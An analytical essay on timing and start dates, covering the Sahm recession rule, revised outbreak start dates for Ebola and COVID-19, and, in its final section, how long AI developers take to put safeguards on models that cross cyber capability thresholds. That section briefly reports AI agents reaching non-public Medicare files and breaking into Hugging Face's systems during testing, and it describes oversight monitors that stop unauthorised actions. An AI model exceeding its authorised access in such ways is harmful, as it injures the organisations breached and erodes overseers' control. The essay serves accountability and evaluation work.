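| August 1981 | November 1981 (3) | January 1982 (5) |
| August 1990 | October 1990 (2) | April 1991 (8) |
| April 2001 | June 2001 (2) | November 2001 (7) |
| January 2008 | February 2008 (1) | December 2008 (11) |
| March 2020 | March 2020 (0) | June 2020 (3) |

The rule's lead over the committee is shorter than the roughly five months it appears to be, because the table gives the month that the unemployment figures describe, and the government publishes those figures early in the following month. Sahm created the rule in 2019, with a threshold that fitted the earlier recessions, so nobody could have used it in 2008.

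Sources disagree about the Sahm rule's mistakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) lists a false signal in November 1976 and two signals that came before a recession began, in December 1959 and October 1969. Michaillat and Saez count no false signals between 1960 and 2022, probably in part because they use unrounded unemployment rates. The record before 1960 is worse. Michaillat tested 4,356 indicators based on unemployment alone, and none detected all 15 recessions between 1929 and 2025 without error.

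### The trigger of 2024

On 2 August 2024 the US government reported that unemployment had reached 4.3% in July. This put the three-month average 0.53 points above its low, which triggered the Sahm rule. Sahm herself doubted the signal, and Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, reported the same day that she was pushing back against predictions of doom.

The wider evidence supported her. The Congressional Research Service reported that GDP grew at 2.8% in the second quarter, and that about a third of the rise in unemployment came from people who had started or resumed looking for work. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* still lists February 2020 as the most recent peak, so the committee has not dated a recession to 2024. Michaillat treats the episode as a slowdown that many detection rules wrongly flagged as a recession.

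Michaillat and Saez found that rounding changed the month in which the rule triggered. The published unemployment rate, rounded to one decimal place, gives 0.53 for July, above the 0.5 threshold. The unrounded rate gives 0.49 for July and 0.54 for August, so the rule triggers a month later. They suggest dating a crossing to whichever month's value is closer to the threshold, which is July for the unrounded data. This convention is useful for any threshold because a tiny change in the data then rarely moves the date.

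They also proposed a rule that requires unemployment to rise and job vacancies to fall. It has two thresholds instead of one. Below 0.3 points the rule gives no signal, above 0.8 a recession has certainly started, and values in between give the probability that one has started. In August 2024 the indicator stood at 0.54, so the probability was (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 48%. The indicator had crossed the lower threshold between March and April, and they wrote that a recession might have started as early as March. The rule had made no errors on data back to 1929, but it still gave a false warning about the next slowdown.

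### Which version of the data

Revisions to official statistics can change a trend's start date. Economists call an estimate as it stood on a given day a vintage. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* uses only the unemployment figures available in each month, so users can see what the rule would have signalled at the time. The government revises recent unemployment rates every January, mostly to update its seasonal adjustment. These revisions are usually small, but a change of 0.04 percentage points would have been enough to cancel the July 2024 trigger.

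GDP revisions can even change whether a recession appears to have happened. A popular rule of thumb defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. Michaillat, drawing on a review by the economist James Hamilton, reports that the 2001 figures available in January 2002 gave no clear sign of a recession, but by the end of 2002 the revised figures had GDP falling for three quarters in a row. The NBER's answers, last revised in October 2025, give 2001 as a recession without two consecutive quarters of decline. Someone applying the rule would have found no recession at first, then a recession, and then none again.

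Michaillat prefers unemployment and vacancies because statisticians can count jobseekers and vacancies more easily than they can add up everything an economy produces. This is a good argument for using them in real time. Revised GDP figures may well be more accurate for a historical study, but a researcher who uses them to judge what officials did in 2001 is relying on numbers those officials did not have.

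### Timing the policy response

Congress passed two large stimulus laws in response to the 2008 recession. President Bush signed the first, which sent tax rebates to households, on 13 February 2008. President Obama signed the second, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, on 17 February 2009. President Trump signed the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law, on 27 March 2020. The table gives the delay to each law in calendar months.

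| Start of the clock | 2008 rebates | 2009 stimulus | 2020 relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak month | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| First month of the recession | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Month of the Sahm trigger | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Month the NBER announced the peak | −10 | 2 | −3 |

The official start and the Sahm trigger give similar delays here because unemployment rose quickly in both recessions. The delays would differ more for the recession that began in December 1973. The Sahm rule did not trigger until June 1974, so counting from the trigger would shorten any measured delay by six months.

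The announcement is a poor starting point for either recession, because two of the three laws came before it. An evaluator who counted from December 2008 would credit Congress with a two-month response in 2009, although more than a year had passed since the peak.

The recession's official start is better for measuring how long households waited for help, while the trigger is fairer for judging officials who knew the rule. If the trigger is used, the clock should start when the government publishes the figures. For the 2008 rebates and the CARES Act, the government published them after the president had signed the law, so legislators had acted on other evidence.

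Measuring delays only for confirmed recessions also leaves out false alarms. If Congress had adopted Sahm's proposal in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, the July 2024 figures could have triggered payments worth 0.7% of GDP, or about $200 billion. The delay from the trigger would have been very short, even though there was no recession.

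## Revising the date when earlier evidence turns up

The committee that dates US recessions avoids revisions by waiting months before it names a date. Outbreak investigators have to name a start much sooner, and they often revise it. The 7-1-7 Alliance notes in its reference guide that officials often don't know the emergence date when they first detect an event, and that the date may change as investigators find earlier cases.

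Most of these changes move the start date earlier. They matter most when someone compares outbreaks, because investigators search much harder for the start of some outbreaks than others.

### How investigators find an earlier start

The oldest method is to trace cases backwards. On 19 September 2022, a laboratory in Uganda confirmed that a man who had died the day before had Sudan virus, which causes a form of Ebola disease. Kabami, Ario and colleagues (2024), in *Ebola disease outbreak caused by the Sudan virus in Uganda, 2022*, describe how investigators then read medical records and interviewed health workers and relatives to find people who had died or recovered before anyone knew of the outbreak. They found 22 probable cases in addition to the 142 confirmed. According to *An Epidemic Model for Multi-Intervention Outbreaks*, 19 of the 22 came before the first confirmed patient. The earliest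 fell ill on 8 August.

An outbreak's start date depends on what counts as a case. In *Outbreak of Ebola Virus Disease Caused by Sudan ebolavirus*, Kiggundu, Ario and colleagues (2022) defined a probable case as a person who died with suspected Ebola and had a direct link to a confirmed case but no laboratory result. If they had counted only laboratory-confirmed cases, the recorded start would almost certainly be later and the measured delay shorter.

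Stored samples give firmer evidence because they have a recorded collection date and a laboratory can test them long afterward. One such sample showed that Omicron was in South Africa 28 days before the first reported case. But a positive sample shows only that the hazard was present by its collection date, and the hazard could have started much earlier.

A molecular clock uses the mutations that a virus accumulates as it spreads to estimate when the sampled viruses last shared an ancestor. Suppose a virus gains about 20 mutations a year along each line of descent, and two samples taken on 15 May differ by 10 mutations. Both lines have been changing since they split, so the calculation is:

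time since the common ancestor = differences / (2 × mutations per line per year) = 10 / 40 = 0.25 years

That is about 91 days, which puts the ancestor on 13 February. Because mutations arise at random, two samples with the same history could easily have differed by 7 mutations or 13, which would have moved the estimate to 12 March or 16 January. More samples, taken over a longer period, narrow the range.

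The common ancestor also may not be the virus in the first patient. If the first patient infected four people and only one of them passed the virus on, every later sample descends from that person's virus. The clock then can't date the outbreak any earlier than that person's infection, so the estimate is later than the true start. If the virus jumped from animals to people more than once, the estimate may instead be too early, because the common ancestor may have lived in an animal before any person was ill.

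Some mutations offer a clue about which of these happened. In 2026 an international team sequenced virus samples from 22 patients in an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another cause of Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, the samples differed by 25 mutations in total, nine of which carried the mark of ADAR, an enzyme that alters viral genes in human cells. The researchers took this as a sign that the virus had been spreading among people for months. Other mammals have ADAR too, so these mutations are supporting evidence at best. The team also had too few genomes, all collected in May, to estimate exactly when the spread began.

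### Four outbreaks and their competing starts

The table gives published start dates for four outbreaks. The delays for the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19 end at the public announcement, which is easier to date than the first record.

| Outbreak and end of the clock | Published start | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa, announced 23 March 2014 | Before 6 December 2013 | Death of the first child | More than 107 days |
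| | 26 December 2013 | First symptoms of the same child | 87 days |
| COVID-19, announced 31 December 2019 | Mid-October to mid-November 2019 | Molecular clock | 46–77 days |
| | 8 December 2019 | Earliest symptoms, first version | 23 days |
| | 11 December 2019 | Earliest symptoms, corrected | 20 days |
| Mpox, international spread detected May 2022 | 2016 or earlier | Mutations left by a human enzyme | More than 5 years |
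| Sudan virus, Uganda, detected 17 September 2022 | 5 August 2022 | Date in a 7-1-7 presentation | 43 days |
| | 8 August 2022 | Symptoms of the first probable case | 40 days |

Accounts of the West African epidemic agree on the first known patient, a small boy in the Guinean village of Meliandou, but not on when he fell ill. WHO's *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* gives 26 December 2013 for his first symptoms and 28 December for his death. Baize, Pannetier and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Zaire Ebola virus disease in Guinea*, put his death on 6 December. Delays counted from these two death dates differ by about three weeks. The arithmetic can also be wrong once the dates are settled. *The geography of waiting* counts from 28 December to 23 March and calls the delay more than three months, but it is 85 days, slightly less than three months.

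For the West African outbreak, the end date of the delay moves even more than the start date. *Understanding Ebola* reports that the head of the village health post told district officials about five rapidly fatal cases of diarrhoea on 24 January 2014. Local investigators concluded that it was cholera. Guinea's health ministry issued its first alert on 13 March. The delay from 26 December is 29 days to the January report, 77 to the ministry's alert and 87 to the announcement. The 7-1-7 rules support using the January date, because an early record counts even when the person who made it suspected the wrong disease. The remaining 58 days before the announcement then count towards the later steps. A reviewer who finds an old report can therefore move the detection date back too, and shift the blame from the people watching for outbreaks to the people who received the report.

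The date of the earliest known COVID-19 case has been moved later. The joint WHO-China report of 2021 listed a patient whose symptoms began on 8 December 2019 as the earliest case. Later that year, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey argued that this patient had developed COVID-19 about a week after that date. The earliest known patient was then a seafood seller who fell ill on 11 December, which shortened the measured delay by three days. Pekar and colleagues (2021) instead used a molecular clock, with simulations to allow for the time between the first infection and the common ancestor, and estimated that the first case occurred between mid-October and mid-November.

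The December dates are for the earliest patient anyone has identified, while the autumn range is for a first infection that nobody has found. A December date is better for comparisons with most other outbreaks, since few of them have a molecular estimate, but the molecular estimate gives a better idea of how long the virus spread unnoticed.

The delay in the mpox row depends heavily on which event is being timed. O'Toole and colleagues (2023) found so many mutations typical of APOBEC3, a human enzyme that works somewhat like ADAR, that they concluded the virus had been passing between people since at least 2016. Health authorities detected its wide international spread in May 2022, but Nigeria had already reported an outbreak in 2017. If that outbreak was part of the same chain of transmission, the event was on record long before 2022, and a delay of five years overstates how long it went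 undetected.

The two Ugandan start dates are only three days apart, but an error in the delay has circulated more widely than either date. In *Introduction to 7-1-7*, Lamorde (2023), the 7-1-7 Alliance's project director, gives an emergence date of 5 August, a detection date of 17 September and a delay of 46 days, although the dates are 43 days apart. Resolve to Save Lives' *How Uganda improved its Ebola response in just three years* repeats the 46-day figure and compares it with 10 days for the 2025 outbreak.

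The detection date is sound, since Kiggundu and colleagues record that the national emergency centre learned of the suspected case on 17 September. The 46 days most likely come from counting to 20 September, when the ministry declared the outbreak. That would count the three days after detection twice, because Lamorde's nine-day response period runs from 17 to 26 September. Counting from 2 August to detection would also give 46 days, but the epidemiological studies support neither 2 nor 5 August. Kiggundu and colleagues and Kabami and colleagues both give 8 August, so the best figure is 40 days.

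The correction barely affects the claim that Uganda improved, since 40 days is still four times as long as 10. The 10-day figure is a bigger reason for doubt. Resolve to Save Lives counts from 19 January 2025, when a nurse at a Kampala hospital fell ill. The nurse may well have caught the virus from a patient, in which case the outbreak began before that date.

### A start date still on the move

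The start date of the 2026 outbreak in Congo is being revised as new evidence turns up. The government declared the outbreak on 15 May. The probable index case was initially a health worker who fell ill on 24 April, according to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, which covers events up to 10 June. Other evidence has since pointed to much earlier start dates.

| Published start | Evidence | Days to the declaration |
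|---|---|---|
| 24 April | First symptoms of the probable index case | 21 |
| 30 March | Red Cross report of fear after a series of deaths | 46 |
| February | Genetic sequencing, announced by WHO | 76–103 |
| 25 January or earlier | A death in a chain that researchers reconstructed | 110 or more |

DW's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* reports that, three days after the declaration, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) criticised a "significant delay" of about three weeks. The delay now looks roughly four or five times as long.

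The January date comes from researchers who interviewed about 100 people in and around the mining town of Mongbwalu, including coffin makers and cemetery guards (Tasamba, 2026, *Study suggests Congo's Ebola outbreak began months before detection*). They looked for households where at least two people had died within 21 days with symptoms that fitted Ebola. They also read doctors' notes, WhatsApp messages and funeral biographies. From this evidence, they identified more than 500 suspected cases between mid-January and 15 May.

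The method will include some households that had a different infection, and there is usually no blood sample to check. The same doubt applies to the deaths behind the Red Cross date. However, genetic evidence also suggests that the outbreak began early in the year. Boston 25 News' *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* reports that WHO used sequencing to estimate a February start, and ERR's experts say January or February. A delay of about three months or more is therefore much more plausible than three weeks, although the exact start date is very uncertain.

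The Red Cross report is dated 16 May, the day after the declaration, but the account of events up to June still begins its chronology on 24 April, though it mentions several weeks of undetected spread starting in early April. *Estimates of Serial Interval and Reproduction Number of Sudan Virus, Uganda* (Marziano, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2023) refers to probable cases from mid-August 2022, although Kiggundu and colleagues had published the date of 8 August in November 2022. A paper's publication date does not reliably show how current the evidence for its start date is, so anyone compiling delays needs to know when that evidence was collected.

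### Thorough investigators and recent outbreaks

A team that searches harder finds earlier cases and records a longer delay. The man whose illness revealed the Ugandan outbreak had visited two health facilities between 11 and 15 September, according to *Sudan virus disease outbreak in Uganda*. If nobody had looked for earlier cases, investigators would have started the clock at his first symptoms. The delay to 17 September would probably have been a week or slightly more, and Uganda might have met the seven-day limit. Investigators found the community deaths and 19 earlier probable cases, so the recorded delay is 40 days.

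That longer figure is much more useful. Kabami and colleagues found from the earlier cases that 26 of 43 patients with known histories had first gone to private clinics, and that doctors outside the Ebola units had mostly begun by treating people for malaria, ulcers or typhoid. Lamorde lists poor knowledge of the reporting rules among private clinic staff as one cause of the delay, and proposes more training for them. But a ministry that expects punishment for a long delay has a reason to stop searching for earlier cases once it has a date that makes the delay look acceptable.

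Delays also tend to look shorter for recent outbreaks than for older ones because researchers have had less time to find the first cases. In June, a database would have recorded a 21-day delay for the Congo outbreak. By August, the figure would have been over 100 days. A chart that mixed this outbreak with ones from 2014 would have compared a delay based on a few weeks of investigation with delays based on years of it.

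Revised start dates complicate claims about progress. Fieldhouse and colleagues describe positive trends in timeliness in Uganda between 2018 and 2022, using dates from outbreak reports. If the starts of the older outbreaks were better researched, that could explain part of the trend. But Ugandan investigators also gained experience over those years, and more skilled tracing would have made the later measured delays longer, which could have hidden some of the progress. Without a record of when each start date entered the reports, it is hard to tell which effect was larger.

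### Counting one outbreak as several

A country can report a shorter average delay by timing each district separately. The same can happen when an outbreak crosses a border and each country times its own part, as Uganda did with the Congo outbreak in 2026. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, started the clock on 8 May, when the earliest known patient crossed the border. A community leader alerted the health ministry on 14 May, so detection took six days and met the target.

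Reuters' *Animal to human* (2026) reports that genetic analysis confirmed the link between the Ugandan and Congolese cases. Counted as one event, the outbreak had been running for at least 20 days when Uganda recorded it, or at least 109 days if it began by 25 January.

Starting at the border is fair to Ugandan officials, who could not have examined a patient in Congo. But it departs from the rule for non-endemic diseases, which counts from the first symptoms. Most of Uganda's imported cases were people seeking specialised medical care, so the earliest patient may well have been ill on arrival. If the symptoms began two days before the crossing, the delay would be eight days and Uganda would have missed the limit. Kayiwa and colleagues compare their result with the five-country study, but that study dated events by the usual rules. Informal warnings about the cases in Congo also helped Uganda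 detect the disease. Sharing such warnings is good practice, but it makes the six days a poor measure of how quickly the country would detect a new outbreak of its own.

Sometimes it is plainly right to split linked cases into separate events. In August 2022 Congo confirmed a single fatal Ebola case in North Kivu. *Risk group-4 virus emergent threats* explains that sequencing traced it to a survivor of the 2018–2020 outbreak who still carried the virus. *Epidemiology of Ebolaviruses from an Etiological Perspective* reports that Guinea's outbreak of February 2021 may have begun in a similar way, with a survivor of the 2013–2016 epidemic. The 7-1-7 rule allows the clock to start at the first linked case, so a literal reading would give Guinea a delay of about seven years, which would not measure its surveillance in 2021.

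The usual rule for ending an Ebola outbreak offers a reasonable way to decide whether a new case belongs to an earlier outbreak. Uganda waited 42 days, twice the longest incubation period, after the burial of the last confirmed case before declaring its 2022 outbreak over. A case that appears after at least 42 days without known cases could count as a new event, while one that appears sooner would belong to the old event, whichever district it is in. Officials could still time each district separately to see how well warnings spread, as long as they kept those delays out of the national average. The rule depends on how well people searched during the gap, because missed cases would make one long outbreak look like two.

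### An average that falls when nothing improves

In this invented example, a country has three outbreaks every year, which always go undetected for 10, 20 and 30 days, an average of 20. By the end of the year of the outbreaks, investigators estimate delays of 6, 10 and 14 days from the evidence they have. A year later they estimate 8, 15 and 22, and after two years they reach the true figures. The table shows the average estimated delay in days for each year's outbreaks at each stage.

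| Year of the outbreaks | End of the same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 2024 | 10 | 15 | Not yet known |
| 2025 | 10 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

At the end of 2025, the health ministry publishes the latest figure for each year: 20 days for 2023, 15 for 2024 and 10 for 2025. The delay appears to have halved in two years, but surveillance has not changed.

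Splitting one outbreak into several events makes progress look greater. Suppose one of the 2025 outbreaks spreads to two neighbouring districts, where staff have heard the news and detect it in two days. If the ministry counts these as separate events, for a total of five, the 2025 average falls to 6.8 days. Three of the five events meet the seven-day limit, compared with none of the three from 2023.

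Better investigation can also make detection look slower. If the ministry had trained its investigators so well that they found every true start by the end of 2025, the average for that year would be 20 days. Anyone comparing it with the first estimates for 2023 and 2024 would conclude that detection was taking twice as long.

### Three ways to handle revised dates

The simplest remedy is to keep each earlier date beside the revised one. In the invented country, this means publishing the whole table, so that readers can go down a column and see that nothing changed. This takes little work, because staff only have to add a new dated entry when evidence arrives, without overwriting the old one. For Uganda in 2022, the record would look like this.

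| Evidence available by | Start | Delay to 17 September |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2022 | 13 August or earlier, from the first of six community deaths | At least 35 days |
| 31 October 2022 | 8 August, from the first probable case | 40 days |
| 10 January 2023, end of field investigations | 8 August | 40 days |

The record also shows that the date had settled, since more than two further months of fieldwork did not change it. Readers can trust the figure of 40 days for Uganda more than any current figure for Congo. But if a report only lists the successive versions of a figure, readers have to choose one themselves, and many will choose whichever suits them.

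Another remedy is to set a cut-off in advance and revise the official start only on evidence found before it. This gives every outbreak the same time for investigation, so the averages become comparable. In the invented example, a cut-off at the end of the year gives a delay of 10 days in all three years, which is half the true delay but shows the correct trend.

The length of the cut-off is a compromise. Kayiwa and colleagues report that WHO recommends holding an early action review in the first or second week, and many countries will naturally date the start then. For Uganda in 2022, a cut-off two weeks after the declaration would have captured at least 35 of the 40 days of delay, since local leaders had reported the deaths by 19 September. For Congo, it would probably have fixed the official delay at about three weeks. A 90-day cut-off there, ending on 13 August, would have included the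 interviews in Mongbwalu, which appeared on 30 July, and the genetic study, which appeared on 10 August. A cut-off of the same length would still have excluded most of the later research on COVID-19 and mpox, which took a year or more.

Ninety days seems a sensible choice for Ebola, though it rests on only two examples. The length should not depend on when a country holds its review. Uganda had a good reason to hold its 2026 review in the eighth week, because staff were busy controlling the outbreak, but a country that reviews later has more time to find early cases and will tend to look slower.

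A cut-off also gives officials a reason to put off awkward enquiries until it has passed. It can't correct for differences in effort, because a team that interviews coffin makers for 90 days will find more than one that stays in the capital. A minimum search would help. The rule could require every team to check the registers of both public and private clinics, ask local leaders about unusual deaths, and keep looking back until it reaches 42 days with no linked case.

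The remaining option is to use the backdated start for learning and the vintage for judging. The backdated start is better for learning because each earlier case is a missed chance to detect the outbreak. The argument for judging by the vintage is that nobody should be held responsible for evidence that appeared years later. That argument works well for a recession, where officials had a set of figures on the day of the decision. It is weaker for outbreak detection, because officials had no start date until somebody noticed the outbreak, so the vintage reflects how much investigators found soon afterwards. A ministry that ignored warnings in January and then investigated badly in May would have a short delay on its early vintage.

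It is better to judge countries mainly by their notification and response delays, which don't change when the emergence date does. A regulator or donor that also wants to judge detection should use the vintage at a fixed age, such as 90 days, and check that the country carried out the minimum search. It should treat a later revision as grounds for a new judgement only if the authorities had the evidence at the time, as they had the village health post's report in Guinea. A mutation that nobody could have sequenced until May should not count against them. The same distinction applies to AI models that testers re-examine with better methods.

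## Choosing a start date for a gain in AI capability

AI developers test their models for abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making biological weapons. Several have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of such an ability, called a capability threshold. A timeliness metric for these promises would count the days from the gain in ability to the safeguard.

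Each AI model can usually do a little more than the one before it, so no single day separates a safe model from a dangerous one. Incidents are much easier to time. For example, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September.

### Seven places to start the clock

In this invented example, a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and lets its staff use it from 8 March. On 20 March a tester sees the model complete part of a simulated cyberattack. On 10 April the model passes the test that counts as evidence of a dangerous ability under the developer's rules, and on 24 April the developer declares that the model has reached the threshold. On 1 May the developer switches on a system that monitors the model and can stop it, and on 5 May it releases the model. On 5 November another company publishes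 an equally capable model that anyone can download.

| Start of the clock | Date | Delay to the monitoring system |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 March | 61 days |
| First internal use | 8 March | 54 days |
| First suggestive test | 20 March | 42 days |
| Test passed under a stated rule | 10 April | 21 days |
| Developer's declaration | 24 April | 7 days |
| Public release | 5 May | −4 days |
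| Equal ability in an open model | 5 November | −188 days |

The end of training is the closest equivalent to a first infection, because the model has the capability by then, whether or not anyone has tested for it. But training often has no clear end. After the first long phase, developers continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and improves based on its scores. They save many versions of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

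The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one finished a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. If the two were equally able, the newer one would still do at least that much better by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation that no model had finished before, so the gain is probably real. AISI concluded that notable jumps in ability can happen without a new release.

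First internal use is a good starting point because that is when a model begins to work on a company's real systems. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), and announced the model on 7 April. A clock that starts at the announcement leaves out the first 42 days of internal use.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, notes that Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before wider internal use. According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

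The main drawback of first internal use as a start date is that outsiders learn the date only if the developer publishes it. Harm can also occur before then, during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later.

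Starting the clock at the first suggestive test has the drawbacks of any first signal, and it gives a company a reason to run fewer tests. It is also unclear what counts as suggestive. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not reached the company's "High" level of cyber ability, but said it expected later models to do so "in the near future". This was a forecast, much like the drought forecasts that came before the Somali famine.

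If the developer chooses a test and its pass mark in advance, everyone gets the same start date from when a model passes it. That date still depends on the pass mark. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint passes if a model must finish AISI's simulation once, but only the newer checkpoint passes if it must finish at least half the time, which makes the start date later.

The date a model first passes a test is only the latest possible start date for the ability. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, and more effort might have produced a pass earlier.

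The date a developer declares the gain is easy to find, but the developer can delay the declaration to make its response look faster, as a government can with a drought.

Public release is the easiest date for outsiders to check, and it is when the public first gets access to the model. But OpenAI and others have promised to put safeguards in place before they release a model that has crossed a threshold. A company that keeps this promise will always have a delay of zero or less when measured from release, so the release date is useful for checking compliance but not for measuring how quickly the company responded.

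The release of an equally capable open model comes too late to be the start date for measuring the original developer's response. It works better as a deadline for everyone else to respond, because after that people can get the capability without going through that developer.

### Unable to rule out, or able to demonstrate

Developers have written frameworks for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber ability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal.

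OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks that it sets in advance. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research. The panel also weighs other evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendation. The clock could therefore start at the test result, the panel's decision or the leadership's approval. OpenAI may also begin work on safeguards before any of these if a model looks likely to cross the threshold.

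The start date depends heavily on how much proof the developer requires. A developer that acts as soon as it can't rule out a dangerous ability in effect starts the clock at the first signal, while one that waits until somebody has demonstrated the ability starts it at confirmation.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: hacking puzzles at professional level, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and operations across a simulated network. OpenAI regards passing all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests are simpler than real attacks on defended systems. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI applied the High safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

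Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful. He wrote on X that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). Someone compiling dates from his post would record a confirmation on 5 February, while someone using the system card would record a first signal that day and leave the confirmation blank.

The date may also have depended on a very small difference in scores. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short of High because it was not consistent enough. It scored 87% on the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the models differed by about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. With a slightly lower pass mark, the clock for High might have started one model earlier.

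Anthropic had used a similar rule in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. These safeguards are meant for models that could help people make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule it out. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set alert thresholds for its tests, intended to flag a model before it reaches the dangerous level. Starting the clock at such an alert should give an earlier date than either of the other rules, as long as the tests are run often enough to catch a model crossing the threshold.

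If a developer acts before an ability is proven and the model turns out not to have it, users have been restricted for nothing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Waiting for a demonstration avoids needless restrictions, but people may be using the model without the stronger safeguards in the meantime. For an ability that could cause severe harm, acting while the ability is still in doubt seems the better rule. It also makes the start date somewhat harder to postpone, because a company can nearly always ask for one more test before it calls an ability proven.

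### The cyber chronology of 2026

Mythos Preview provided the next public signal after GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* quotes AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack from start to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

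This result is not evidence of Critical ability in OpenAI's sense, because AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended and the model starts with access already gained, whereas Critical requires success against well-protected targets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also reports a dispute over how large the jump was. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed its launch. AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. These results make Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but they also gave OpenAI evidence about one of its own models before it assessed the next one.

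On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in its then-unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion "last night", after several days of test results and expert assessments, so the first signal under OpenAI's own rule came on 6 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August.

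OpenAI confirmed the gain on 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical. By then Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on that test than the previous model. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. This came much closer to demonstrating the ability in the definition than anything OpenAI had published about GPT-5.3-Codex.

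OpenAI released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a new safeguard, started the same day, that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. It checks the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stops actions that may be unauthorised. The table gives the delay from each possible start date to this safeguard.

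| Start of the clock | Date | Delay to external monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI expects models to reach High soon | November 2025 | 277–306 days |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 5 February 2026 | 210 days |
| Anthropic staff begin using Mythos Preview | 24 February | 191 days |
| AISI reports that Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack | 7–30 April | 126–149 days |
| OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra | 6 August | 28 days |
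| OpenAI announces this conclusion | 7 August | 27 days |
| OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | 1 September | 2 days |
| OpenAI releases Astra | 3 September | 0 days |

The first four rows concern models other than Astra, and OpenAI's two rows also concern a lower threshold, so none of the four measures a delay in responding to Astra. They are more useful for measuring warning time. OpenAI first treated a model as High 182 days before finding that it could not rule out Critical.

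OpenAI had not used all of that time to prepare. In its 2025 framework, it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it.

The fairest start date for judging how OpenAI responded to Astra is 6 August. On that day the company had a reason to act under its own rule, and it could not have objected to a date it chose itself. Counting from the designation gives a delay of two days, mostly because the designation came late. OpenAI had spent 26 days gathering evidence since the first signal, and had been strengthening its safeguards throughout.

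The public had no access to Astra before 3 September, and OpenAI stated on 7 August that it already monitored all internal uses in which Astra worked as an agent, including training and testing. The 28 days therefore do not mean that Astra ran unmonitored. If internal monitoring counts as the safeguard, the delay from 6 August is at most one day.

Neither figure covers the time before 6 August. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September don't state when Astra's training ended or when staff first used it. If, hypothetically, staff had started on 1 July, they could have used Astra for up to 37 days before the stronger monitoring was in place. An evaluator would need the real date to learn how long a dangerous model went without adequate safeguards.

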